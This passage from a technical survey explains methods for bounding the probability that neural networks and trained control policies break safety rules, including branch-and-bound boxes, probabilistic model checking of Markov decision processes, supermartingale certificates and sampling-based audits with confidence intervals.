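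Income rises with each of the three inputs, so the network's output should too. After training on the unbiased data, the network broke this monotonicity requirement for one input on about 20% of the input volume. That input is the hourly wage in the paper's text but hours per week in the plot's caption. The query compares uniformly drawn pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, so the 20% is a share of possible pairs and a poor guide to how many real people the fault would affect. Because the requirement is strict, some of the 20% may also come from regions where the network's output is flat.

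The network trained on the biased data satisfied all three monotonicity requirements and was less sensitive to people overstating their experience. But as its accuracy rose, women's chance of a positive prediction fell sharply relative to men's. Someone who had checked only accuracy, monotonicity and robustness would have preferred this network.

### The cost of exact integration

WMI is slow because the number of regions can double with every ReLU and the integral over each region becomes harder to compute as the number of inputs grows. Morettin and colleagues addressed the growth in regions with two techniques, which they tested on a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. For each of 100 test points, the solver had to decide whether the prediction changes with probability above 10% within a distance ε of the point.

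The first technique is pruning. Bound propagation identifies ReLUs that can't switch between active and inactive near the test point, and the solver drops the impossible case. This cut the average time per point from 7.9 seconds to 0.35 at ε = 0.01, and from 276 seconds to 71 at ε = 0.1. Pruning also works for other models. For a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, it cut the time at ε = 0.1 from 230 seconds to 1.4.

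Partitioning divides the remaining problem into as many as 16 parts and solves them one by one. The solver stops as soon as the total probability of the violations it has found exceeds the 10% limit. At ε = 0.2, 12 of the 100 points exceeded the limit. Their average time fell from 5,067 seconds to 3,651 with the parts in random order, and to 2,744 when a sampling heuristic chose the parts and their order. The heuristic gave no such advantage over random order on random forests. At 72 points the prediction never changed, so the solver could not stop early and the time stayed at about 100 seconds. The other 16 points had some violations nearby, but with a total probability below 10%. A yes/no verifier would have rejected these 16 along with the 12 that exceeded the limit.

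Even with both techniques, a bad point took about 46 minutes on average, for a network with three inputs.

### Safe, unsafe and undecided boxes

If the requirement is a threshold, a range that lies entirely on one side of it is enough for a verdict. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute such ranges by dividing the input space into boxes. For independent inputs, the probability of a box is just the product of one probability per input, so no complicated integration is necessary. This includes Gaussian inputs, whereas most exact WMI solvers need densities made of polynomial pieces. The algorithm starts with one undecided box that contains every input, and repeats three steps:

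1. Choose the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Use bound propagation to bound the network's output over the box.
3. If every input in the box complies, add the box's probability to the safe total. If every input violates the rule, add it to the unsafe total. Otherwise split the box in two and keep both halves as undecided.

The violation probability is at least the unsafe total and at most 1 minus the safe total. For the small network with uniform inputs and a limit of 0.9, repeated halving first leaves only the inputs between 0.875 and 1, and their mirror image, undecided, so the violation probability is between 0 and 0.125. The next split on each side proves that the inputs above 0.9375 and their mirror image are unsafe, which raises the lower end to 0.0625. Two more splits on each side narrow the range to between 0.094 and 0.109, which contains the true value of 0.1.

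Boetius and colleagues prove that the range always contains the true value if the bounds on the network are valid, and that it shrinks to the true value if the boundary between compliance and violation has probability zero. The algorithm may still never return an answer if the true probability exactly equals the threshold.

They tested it with uniformly distributed inputs on the ACAS Xu property that 35 of 36 networks violate. The exact rates come from an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR.

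| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Range after 1 hour | Range after 1 minute | Range after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.12–1.75% | 0.61–2.26% | 0.17–2.92% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.08–0.29% | 0–1.55% | 0–3.31% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 1.97–2.57% | 1.55–3.10% | 0.90–4.13% |

The ranges came from a desktop computer without a graphics card, and the exact rates from more powerful hardware. Ten seconds were enough to prove that each network violates the property on less than 5% of the inputs. Network 4,9 had the smallest rate and the proportionally widest range. After an hour, the upper end of its range was still more than three times the lower end.

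The same method can check rules that compare probabilities. A common fairness rule requires one group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times another's. If the first rate is between 0.40 and 0.44 and the second is between 0.46 and 0.50, the ratio is at least 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, so the network satisfies the rule. On a set of small fairness problems, the method took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the older tool FairSquare on the problems that both could solve.

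The number of inputs limits the method more than the size of the network does. With n inputs, halving the side of every box multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. In a test based on US census data, the algorithm finished in under half an hour with seven inputs but had not finished after an hour with eight. With four inputs, enlarging the network to 10,000 units hardly changed the running time, although the larger networks probably didn't have more complicated boundaries. Yes/no verifiers can work on images by splitting on ReLUs, but this produces regions that are not boxes, and computing the probability of such a region takes a lot of computation.

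Boetius and colleagues also assume exact arithmetic in their proofs, so rounding errors could in principle make a range from the program miss the true value by a tiny amount.

### Using samples to place the cuts

Halving a box is inefficient if the boundary lies elsewhere. In the small network, cuts very close to −0.9 and 0.9 would have settled almost everything at once. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to estimate where to cut. Their "probabilistic hulls" are boxes aligned with a Gaussian input distribution, so their probabilities are easy to compute.

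The algorithm again starts with the most probable undecided box. It runs the network on sample inputs from that box. If some comply with the rule and others violate it, the algorithm keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the limit. It then fits a regression tree, which divides the box into smaller boxes along the apparent boundary, and the bound-propagation method CROWN checks each new box. Unlucky samples lead to badly placed cuts and a longer running time, but they can't make the range wrong, because only boxes that CROWN has certified count as safe or unsafe.

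On nine ACAS Xu networks, the new method took 47 to 386 seconds with a graphics processor and returned ranges 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. ProbStar, a tool that tracks sets of inputs through ReLU networks, took 145 to 747 seconds on ordinary processors and returned ranges 4.6 to 12.0 points wide. Without parallel computing, the new method took 2 to 30 minutes and ProbStar took 22 to 112 minutes.

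The two tools complement each other more than these widths suggest. The new method proved a lower maximum for the violation probability on all nine networks, which is what a safety case needs, but ProbStar proved a higher minimum on eight of them. For network 1-6, the new method's range was 0 to 1.5% and ProbStar's was 0.3% to 6.6%. Both ranges are guaranteed, so the true probability must lie between 0.3% and 1.5%.

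Li and colleagues also compared their method with a basic branch-and-bound algorithm that always halves the longest side of a box. The basic algorithm reached the two-hour limit on all nine networks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the method of Boetius and colleagues, which usually estimates which cut would tighten the bounds most and has a valid range available whenever it stops. A second test, on networks with a different activation function (tanh), did report the basic algorithm's ranges. The basic algorithm reached its 30-minute limit on seven of nine networks and left ranges up to 23 points wide. The sample-guided method finished in 1 to 22 minutes, with ranges of at most 8 points.

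The hardest test was a controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs. Two rules require it to push back when the rocket tilts to the right or to the left. These are the results with parallel computing:

| Network and rule | Width, sample-guided | Time | Width, ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, right tilt | 65 points | 34 s | 72 points | 141 s |
| 0, left tilt | 27 points | 24 s | 83 points | 225 s |
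| 1, right tilt | 23 points | 19 s | 55 points | 225 s |
| 1, left tilt | 8 points | 13 s | 36 points | 117 s |

A range 65 percentage points wide is correct but nearly useless. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm can make the range as narrow as the user wants if it continues until the total probability of the undecided boxes is small enough. In the experiments, however, they stopped once each undecided box had a small probability. For the rocket, they ignored boxes with a probability below 0.001, and 650 such boxes can add up to 65 percentage points.

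### Mapping the unsafe region

To repair a controller, an engineer needs to know where the violations are and how probable they are. Marzari and colleagues' 2023 exact counting method provides both. For each region, it uses a yes/no verifier to check whether any input violates the rule and whether any input complies. If both are true, it splits the region and repeats the checks on each part. For a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, the method classified all 10,201 possible inputs and found 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%. On larger networks, the number of regions can grow exponentially.

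In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) certify sets of inputs that need not be boxes. Linear bound propagation yields a linear function that never exceeds the network's safety margin, so every input where this function is at least zero must comply. A verifier can therefore certify part of a region without splitting it further. After a single split at x = 0, the bounds for the small network are exact and certify all inputs from −0.9 to 0.9. The tool, PREMAP2, splits on ReLUs and can process image networks. It was at least ten times as fast as its predecessor on control tasks.

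The volume of the certified region is hard to compute, so PREMAP2 estimates the region's share of the input space from random samples and can attach a confidence interval. Every input in the region is still guaranteed to comply.

In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) make the guarantee about the region probabilistic too. Their tool, RF-ProVe, searches for input boxes in which the network's output has a chosen property, such as complying with a rule. It trains decision trees on 20,000 labelled inputs, keeps the boxes in which every labelled input has the property, and tests each box on fresh samples. If less than a fraction R of a box has the property, the probability that n independent samples all have it is below Rⁿ. With R = 0.995, about 1,380 samples bring this probability below 0.001.

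Without the extra test on fresh samples, more than 3% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned was wrong on two of three control tasks, compared with 0.3% with it. On the hardest task, in which one aircraft must join another in formation, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the target region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. The original PREMAP covered 79% with 1,002 regions in 656 seconds, but its regions contained no errors. The experiments did not include the faster PREMAP2.

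Even 0.3% may be too much for a strict prohibition, since a box that RF-ProVe labels compliant can contain violations. The 0.001 also applies to each box separately, so the chance of accepting at least one bad box grows with the number of candidates. Such maps may be more useful for finding faults than for certifying their absence. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), for example, uses approximate maps while training networks that certify safe behaviour, to reduce the number of rounds of training and verification.

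All these methods also need an input distribution, and an engineer may not know which one is realistic. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that starts from a set of possible distributions, including uncertainty about how the inputs depend on each other, and produces a guaranteed range that covers all of them. The method has not been implemented yet, so nobody has measured how wide these ranges would be for a real controller.

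## Violations over a whole run

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 10,000 in about 17 minutes. If each decision has an independent 0.0001 chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in that time is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real decisions affect the situations that follow, so an accurate figure requires a model of the environment, such as a Markov decision process (MDP).

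Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a yard. At each step it falls off a loading ramp with probability 0.01, reaches the door with probability 0.09, and otherwise remains in the yard. The run ends at the ramp or the door. Let p be the probability that the robot ever falls. It either falls at once or stays in the yard and faces the same chances again, so

p = 0.01 + 0.9p

and p is 0.1. The chance of a fall within five steps is 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴), or about 0.041.

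### Solving for every state at once

A *probabilistic model checker* does the same calculation for much larger chains. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no unsafe state is reachable from s. For every other state,

x(s) = Σ_s′ P(s → s′) · x(s′)

This gives one equation per state. Value iteration is a common way to solve them. It starts with 0 for every state that isn't unsafe and repeatedly recomputes the left side from the right. For the robot, the results are 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271 and so on. After n rounds, the value is the probability of a fall within n steps, so the method also works for questions with a time limit.

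The program can stop before its result is accurate. If it stops once a round changes the robot's value by less than 0.001, it stops after 23 rounds at 0.091, with an error about nine times the tolerance. This error makes the robot look safer than it is. Some algorithms avoid this by computing an upper bound as well. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of a loose tolerance on a children's board game. Storm computes the best possible chance of winning as 0.631 with its default precision of 10⁻⁶, but as 0.582 with a precision of 0.1. "Exact" model checking therefore usually means exact up to a chosen numerical precision.

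If no policy has been fixed, a model checker can compute the highest violation probability that any policy could have:

x(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

Replacing max with min gives the lowest probability of a violation under any policy. Suppose the robot can also creep, which takes it off the ramp with probability 0.002, to the door with probability 0.038, and otherwise leaves it in the yard. Its chance of ever falling is 0.1 if it always walks and 0.002 / 0.04 = 0.05 if it always creeps. Every policy's chance of falling lies within this range, so the trained network doesn't need to be examined if 0.1 is acceptable, and no training can meet a limit below 0.05.

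If the limit on the chance of ever falling is between 0.05 and 0.1, whether it is met depends on the policy. A stochastic policy that walks or creeps with equal probability has a 0.006 chance of falling and a 0.064 chance of reaching the door at each step. Its chance of ever falling is 0.006 / 0.07, or about 0.086. This is higher than 0.075, the average of the chances for always walking (0.1) and always creeping (0.05). The checker therefore has to combine the actions' probabilities at each step before it solves the equations.

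### Querying the network in each reachable state

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that connects trained policies to Storm. It needs an MDP of the environment and builds the induced Markov chain as follows:

1. Start from the initial state and run the network on it to get an action.
2. Look up in the MDP where that action can lead, and add those states and their probabilities to the chain.
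3. Repeat for every new state until no new ones appear.
4. Label the states in which each predicate holds, and pass the chain to Storm with a PCTL formula.

The original tool handled a stochastic policy by following only its most probable action. Gross and Spieker follow every action that has a positive probability and weight the transitions accordingly, which is how they found the certain collision in Crazy Climber that the shortcut missed. The correction makes the chain larger:

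| Game | Neurons | States, most probable action only | Time | States, all actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 64 | 123 | 2.5 s | 496 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber | 1,024 | 8,192 | 146 s | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance | 64 | 625 | 1.5 s | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

In Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. The Avoidance chain took as long to build as the Crazy Climber chain, despite a far smaller network and fewer states, because each state had about 57 possible successors on average, compared with 7 in Crazy Climber. Almost all the time went into building the chains rather than solving them with Storm.

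The network's size hardly matters because the tool only runs the network and doesn't analyze its weights. A study of how hospitals should stock blood platelets, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), could therefore use a policy with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The same method would work for a decision tree, or for a language model whose prompt depends only on the current state.

The policy doesn't need to see the whole state either. In a study of bridge maintenance with the same short title, *COOL-MC* (2026), the policy receives an observation O(s), and the chain's transitions are

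P(s → s′) = T(s, π(O(s)), s′)

Two states that look alike to the policy get the same action but remain separate in the chain, so the result includes the harm from confusing them. Gross and Spieker exclude policies with memory, because such a policy's next action depends on more than the current state. An engineer could add the memory to the state, but a recurrent network's memory is a list of decimal numbers, which could make nearly every step of every run a new state.

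An exact chain also lets researchers test why a policy behaves as it does. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes removing one input at a time, such as a particular measurement of the patient, and recomputing the probability of survival. The paper also warns that a policy verified on its MDP may not carry over to real clinics. Storm's precision of six decimal places does not measure how well the MDP describes patients.

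The main limit is the number of reachable states. Ten variables with ten values each allow ten billion combinations. Storm can compress models with a regular structure. Volk and colleagues stored the 44,954 transitions of their board game in a decision diagram with 946 nodes, and also removed 95% of its states by merging those that behave identically. A neural policy may prevent such compression because it can choose different actions in otherwise equivalent states.

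### Circuits for rules with a time limit

If the rule has a time limit, the tractable circuits described earlier offer another way to do the calculation. The usual method updates a probability for every state at each step. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) instead represents all paths of the required length symbolically and computes their total probability.

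For the robot, "a fall within five steps" is an OR of five cases: it falls at step one, or it survives step one and falls at step two, and so on. No two cases can occur in the same run, so the OR is deterministic and the probabilities of the cases can be added. The sum is 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + 0.00729 + 0.006561, which is again about 0.041.

This representation helps most when the system has parts that hardly affect each other. Suppose twenty machines break down and get repaired independently, and we want the probability that all of them are broken at step five. The machines have 2²⁰ joint states, about a million, and the usual method updates a probability for each. A circuit can compute the probability that each machine is broken and multiply the twenty probabilities.

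Holtzen and colleagues built Rubicon, a tool that translates models written for the model checker Prism into programs for the inference tool Dice. It scaled better than probabilistic model checkers on selected benchmarks, and they present it as an addition to existing tools. To use it with a neural policy, an engineer would first have to write the policy's choices into the model. The method also covers only a fixed number of steps, so it can't compute the chance of ever falling.

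### Interval MDPs

When states have continuous values, such as a car's speed, a program can't check them one by one, so an abstraction groups them into regions. A stochastic policy usually gives an action slightly different probabilities at different points in a region, so a single number can't describe the whole region. An *interval MDP* instead gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the checker uses the worst values in those ranges.

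Narrow probability ranges can have large effects over a run. In the board game, Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of each face of the die, 1/6, with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best possible chance of winning, 0.631 with a fair die, could then be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use interval MDPs to bound the probability that a neural policy fails within k steps. In their systems the motion itself is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the policy. The procedure starts with the region of possible initial states:

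1. Find the range of each action's probability over the region. A mixed-integer program computes the highest and lowest score the network can give each action, and these scores bound the softmax.
2. If any action's range is wider than a threshold φ, split the region and try again. The program samples 1,000 points to decide where to cut.
3. For each action, compute a region that contains every state the action can lead to.
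4. Repeat from the new regions until the model covers k steps.
5. Compute the highest probability of failure that the ranges allow.

Suppose the policy accelerates with probability between 0.2 and 0.3 throughout a region, accelerating leads to failure, and braking leads back to the same region. The upper bound on the probability of failure within two steps is then 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability never exceeds the upper bound. The ranges also give a lowest value, here 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, but this is not a valid lower bound in general, because the method counts a whole region as a failure if even one state in it is a failure. For the same reason, a high upper bound may be due more to coarse regions than to a dangerous policy.

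These are some of the bounds for one cruise-control policy over seven steps. "Merging" means that the program discards a new region if an earlier one contains it:

| Shape of regions | φ | Merging | Upper bound on crash probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | no | 0.12 | 52 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 |
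| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |

All five bounds are correct, so the crash probability is at most 0.031, the lowest of them. An engineer who ran only the quickest version might have rejected the policy. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing, the bound over 20 steps was 0.63 with merged rectangles and 0 with octagons, and each took about half an hour to compute. A pole-balancing policy had a bound of 0.057 over six steps.

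For networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, these horizons were typically the longest the method could check in three hours. A real cruise controller makes far more than seven decisions on a trip.

### Policy predicate abstraction

Another way to group states is by the predicates they satisfy. With the predicates "x + y ≤ 1" and "the truck is loaded", for example, every state belongs to one of four groups. *Policy predicate abstraction* builds a model of these groups that includes only transitions the policy can cause. It adds predicates until the model is precise enough for a verdict.

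Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend the method from yes/no questions to probabilities. Their policies choose actions deterministically, but an action's outcome can be random. Some outcomes may also have no known probability, in which case the method assumes the worst. The states consist of whole numbers within fixed limits. Given a maximum allowed violation probability, the algorithm runs in a loop:

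1. Start with one predicate, "this state is unsafe", which makes two groups.
2. For each group and action, ask a solver whether the network chooses the action in at least one state of the group, and which groups that action can lead to. Add a transition for every combination that is possible.
3. Compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state in this smaller model. If it is within the limit, the policy is safe and the loop ends.
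4. Otherwise, collect paths to unsafe states, the most probable first, until their total probability exceeds the limit. Check whether the real system can follow them under this policy. If it can, the policy is unsafe and the loop ends.
5. If it can't, add predicates that separate the states the model confused, and return to step 2.

A path in the grouped model can fail to match any real run because the system's rules exclude it or because the network would choose another action somewhere along it. Grouping can also overstate the probability of a violation. Suppose the limit is 0.15 and the model contains two unsafe paths with probability 0.1 each. One is possible only if the run starts with x = 1, and the other only if it starts with x = 2. Their probabilities add up to 0.2 in the model, which exceeds the limit, although the actual probability is at most 0.1 from any one starting state. The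 algorithm then adds the predicate "x ≤ 1", which puts the two starting states into different groups.

Each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group. The number of states is finite, so the loop eventually ends, and Vinzent and colleagues prove that its verdict is then correct. The algorithm can also search for the violation probability itself by moving the limit in steps of 0.05, and throughout the search it keeps a range guaranteed to contain that probability.

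They tested this search on 32 combinations of a planning problem and a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. In the block-stacking problems, for example, blocks randomly drop onto the table, and a state is unsafe if too many lie there. The algorithm finished 16 of the 32 within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For one network with 64-unit layers, it took 7,553 seconds (about two hours) to establish that the violation probability from the worst starting state is between 0.17 and 0.19.

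That was also the safest of the 16 policies. Ten of them had a violation probability of at least 0.95, so the experiments show that the method can expose bad policies but not yet that it can certify a good one. Of the 16 unfinished cases, five had ranges narrower than 0.3 and ten still had a range from 0.1 to 1.

Checking a single threshold can be much quicker than checking the full range. For one policy with a violation probability of about 0.28, the direct check took 399 seconds to prove that the probability is below 0.5, and the search took 1,145 seconds. But for another policy, the direct check of 0.5 ran out of time or memory, while the search proved the bound in 2,056 seconds, probably because the predicates it had found for other limits were useful for this one.

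### Why general model checkers failed on these problems

Vinzent and colleagues also gave the problems to five probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and Prism. Every configuration ran out of time or memory on every problem, except that Storm solved one with six blocks and a 16-unit network in 180 seconds. The new algorithm solved the same problem in less than 80 seconds.

COOL-MC also uses Storm but can handle much larger networks, because it keeps the network outside the model and queries it only for an action. The five model checkers can't take a network as input, so Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into the checkers' modelling languages, with a variable for the value of each neuron. The checkers then had to process the network's arithmetic as part of the model.

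The problems also differ in size. The largest chain that Gross and Spieker built had 40,960 states, whereas Vinzent and colleagues chose problems whose full state spaces are too large to enumerate. COOL-MC would avoid the difficulty with the neurons but would still have to visit every state the policy can reach. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, so its performance on these problems is unknown. Storm's one success suggests that at least some of the policies reach few enough states to visit them all.

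### Policies that are easier to check

Step 2 of the refinement loop needs a solver that can reason about the policy, which is slow for neural networks. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained sets of decision trees to imitate neural policies and verified them with a solver designed for trees. They checked only whether a violation is possible. The trees usually performed about as well as the networks and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. Some were verified in seconds when verification of the original network had not finished after 12 hours.

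They also returned to the Turtlebot policies of Amir and colleagues and asked whether the robot could ever hit a wall that starts K steps away. For a network that avoids the wall, verification time did not grow with K, because the algorithm always found the same small reason the robot is safe. Another network drives into the wall, but the trees that imitated it were safe because they turn away at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence. An imitation of a safe policy could just as easily be unsafe, so it needs its own proof.

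*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, by Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, studies policies that are networks whose hidden units are logical formulas, each an AND or an OR of true/false inputs. The researchers trained these networks to imitate ordinary networks on 26 problems. Within 24 hours, the yes/no version of policy predicate abstraction reached a verdict for 5 of the ordinary networks, 12 of the logical networks trained to copy the ordinary network's chosen action, and 16 of those trained to copy its scores for all actions. The largest speed-up was from 22,528 seconds to 43.

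Most of these 16 verdicts were "unsafe", and only four were proofs of safety. The comparison also favours the logical networks, because Putrich and colleagues trained several for each problem and counted the one with the best verdict, whereas each problem had only one original. Networks that were easier to verify sometimes behaved worse. On some problems, those that copied the scores reached the goal much less often than the originals, by up to 70 percentage points, while those that copied only the chosen action generally matched the originals. Simulated runs revealed a violation in 18 of the 21 original networks that the verifier could not settle.

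### Certificates for continuous systems

A verifier can look for a *certificate* instead of following runs forward. A certificate is a function that gives every state a number and proves a limit on the risk from that state. For a system without randomness, a *barrier function* is enough. Its value is above a threshold in every unsafe state and below it in every starting state, and no step takes the value from below the threshold to above it. The states with values below the threshold therefore form a safe set, like those of the certified controllers in the verification competition.

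In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues used a certificate of this kind for a spacecraft that docks with another while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The certificate proved that the controller is safe, after methods that tried to enclose every state the spacecraft could reach had failed. To make verification feasible, the researchers reduced the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and started the approach within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.

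With random disturbances, a small chance of crossing any threshold may be unavoidable. The certificate V then has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s) in every other state where the run continues, where s′ is the next state under the policy.

The last is the *supermartingale* condition: on average, V never rises. Together the conditions give a bound on the violation probability from any starting state s₀:

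P(ever reaching an unsafe state from s₀) ≤ V(s₀)

To see why, suppose we follow each run until it reaches an unsafe state or ends. The average of V over all runs starts at V(s₀) and never rises. V is at least 1 for every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 for every other run, so the share of unsafe runs can't exceed V(s₀). This is a form of Ville's inequality.

For the robot in the yard, one choice of V is 1 at the ramp, 0 at the door and 0.1 in the yard. The expected value after one step from the yard is 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the condition holds and the robot's chance of ever falling is at most 0.1. A value of 0.2 in the yard also works, since the expected value is then 0.19, but it gives a weaker bound. A value of 0.05 fails because the expected value would be 0.055.

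In continuous systems, a neural network can serve as V. A training program proposes the function by adjusting its weights until the conditions hold at sampled states, and a verifier then checks them at *every* state. If the check fails, the states where it failed can become new training examples. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) applies this approach to systems that move continuously, such as a pendulum under random forces, and uses interval propagation for the check. If f(x) is the average speed of a one-dimensional system and g(x) the strength of the noise, the condition becomes

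V′(x) · f(x) + ½ · V″(x) · g(x)² ≤ 0

The second term accounts for noise, which raises the average of a function that curves upwards. The policy can also be trained together with its certificate, as in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), so that training favours policies for which a proof exists.

A valid certificate can still be very loose. Suppose a lane-keeping controller halves the car's distance x from the centre of the lane at each step, and wind then adds a normally distributed push with variance 1. The car is unsafe if x is 10 or more in either direction. A simple candidate certificate is V(x) = x²/100, whose expected value after one step is x²/400 + 0.01. At the centre of the lane, V is 0 but its expected value after one step is 0.01, so the supermartingale condition fails.

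A weaker condition lets the average value of V rise by at most c per step, and the bound for n steps becomes V(s₀) + c·n. Here c is 0.01, so a car that starts in the centre becomes unsafe within 20 steps with probability at most 0.2. The true probability is below one in a trillion. A better choice of V would lower the bound, but failure to find one would not show that the car is dangerous.

The bound also depends on the assumed noise. If the wind's variance is 4 instead of 1, c rises to 0.04 and the same function proves only that the probability is at most 0.8.

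## Auditing by sampling

An audit by sampling needs only a way to run the policy and a way to recognise a violation, whereas exact methods and certificates need a mathematical description of the policy, its environment or both. The auditor runs the policy many times, counts the runs that break the rule, and calculates how far the observed share could be from the true violation probability. Researchers in formal methods call this *statistical model checking*.

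### The procedure

The auditor settles the first four steps before seeing any results:

1. Fix the policy, including its weights and whether it samples its actions or always takes the most probable one.
2. Fix the distribution of starting situations and the length at which a run ends.
3. Fix the violation test, a program that reads the record of a run and returns 1 if the run broke the prohibition and 0 if it didn't.
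4. Choose a margin of error ε and a probability δ that the result may be off by more than ε. Together they determine the number of runs, n.
5. Draw n independent runs and count the violations, k.
6. Report k/n with an interval that contains the true violation probability with probability at least 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, up to one in twenty such intervals may miss the true value, and nobody can tell from a single interval whether it is one of them.

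The auditor doesn't need the network's weights or the environment's transition probabilities. An outsider can therefore audit a policy whose owner keeps its weights secret, as long as the owner allows queries for its actions. The program also doesn't store the states it visits, so a model with billions of states takes no more memory than a small one. The audit needs a simulator or test site that can be reset before each run, and records detailed enough to reveal a violation.

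### How many runs

Hoeffding's bound limits the probability of a large error, whatever the true violation probability p is:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The auditor needs 18,445 sampled decisions to estimate the car controller's violation probability of 0.276 to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Halving the margin quadruples this number, while raising the confidence to 99.9% about doubles it. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states.

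Hoeffding's bound is cautious, because it doesn't use the exact distribution of the count k, which is binomial. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* does. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have probability δ/2. For the upper end p_U, the equation is

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = δ/2

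where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs are violations. If the car controller breaks the rule in 28 of 100 decisions, the exact interval runs from 0.195 to 0.379, and Hoeffding's from 0.144 to 0.416.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The worst case is a rate of 0.5. About 7,800 runs would be enough at a rate of 0.276, but the auditor doesn't know the rate in advance. A sound compromise is to allocate part of δ to a rough first estimate and use that estimate to plan the main batch.

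Many programs instead use the textbook *normal interval*, which is k/n ± 1.96·√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n) at 95% confidence. It can be very inaccurate when violations are rare. A policy that breaks a rule in 1% of runs completes 100 runs without a violation 37% of the time, and the interval then contains only 0. The "95%" interval therefore misses the true rate in at least 37% of such audits. Budde and colleagues found ten tools that could estimate a probability to a requested precision, and only two of them used a proven method by default.

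An auditor may care about the average damage per run as well as the frequency of violations. Estimating that average reliably requires a known upper limit on the damage, because one very rare, very damaging outcome can determine the average. In an example from Budde and colleagues, such an outcome had a probability of 1/1,000. With 500 runs, the normal 95% confidence interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most batches of 500 runs never included that outcome.

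### When no run breaks the rule

A policy with violation probability p completes n clean runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound after n clean runs is the value of p at which this probability falls to δ:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. This puts all the allowed error on the upper side. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/n.

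The ten-sensor controller described earlier, which errs on one reading in 1,024, has a 38% chance of passing 1,000 random readings without an error. The bound of 0.3% would still be correct, since the true rate is about 0.1%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests on physical robots usually have only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because people have to reset the scene each time. Ten trials without a violation show only that the violation probability is below 26%, and sixty show only that it is below 5%.

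To show that a policy's violation rate is below one in a million, an auditor needs about three million runs without a violation. Hoeffding's bound would require about 1.5 trillion runs. Even three million can be impractical if each run is slow. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), 20 simulations took about 2 seconds with ordinary code and 8,917 seconds when a language model made one agent's decisions. At the slower speed, three million runs would take one machine about 42 years. Methods designed for very low rates can need far fewer runs, but they rely on further assumptions.

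### Stopping early

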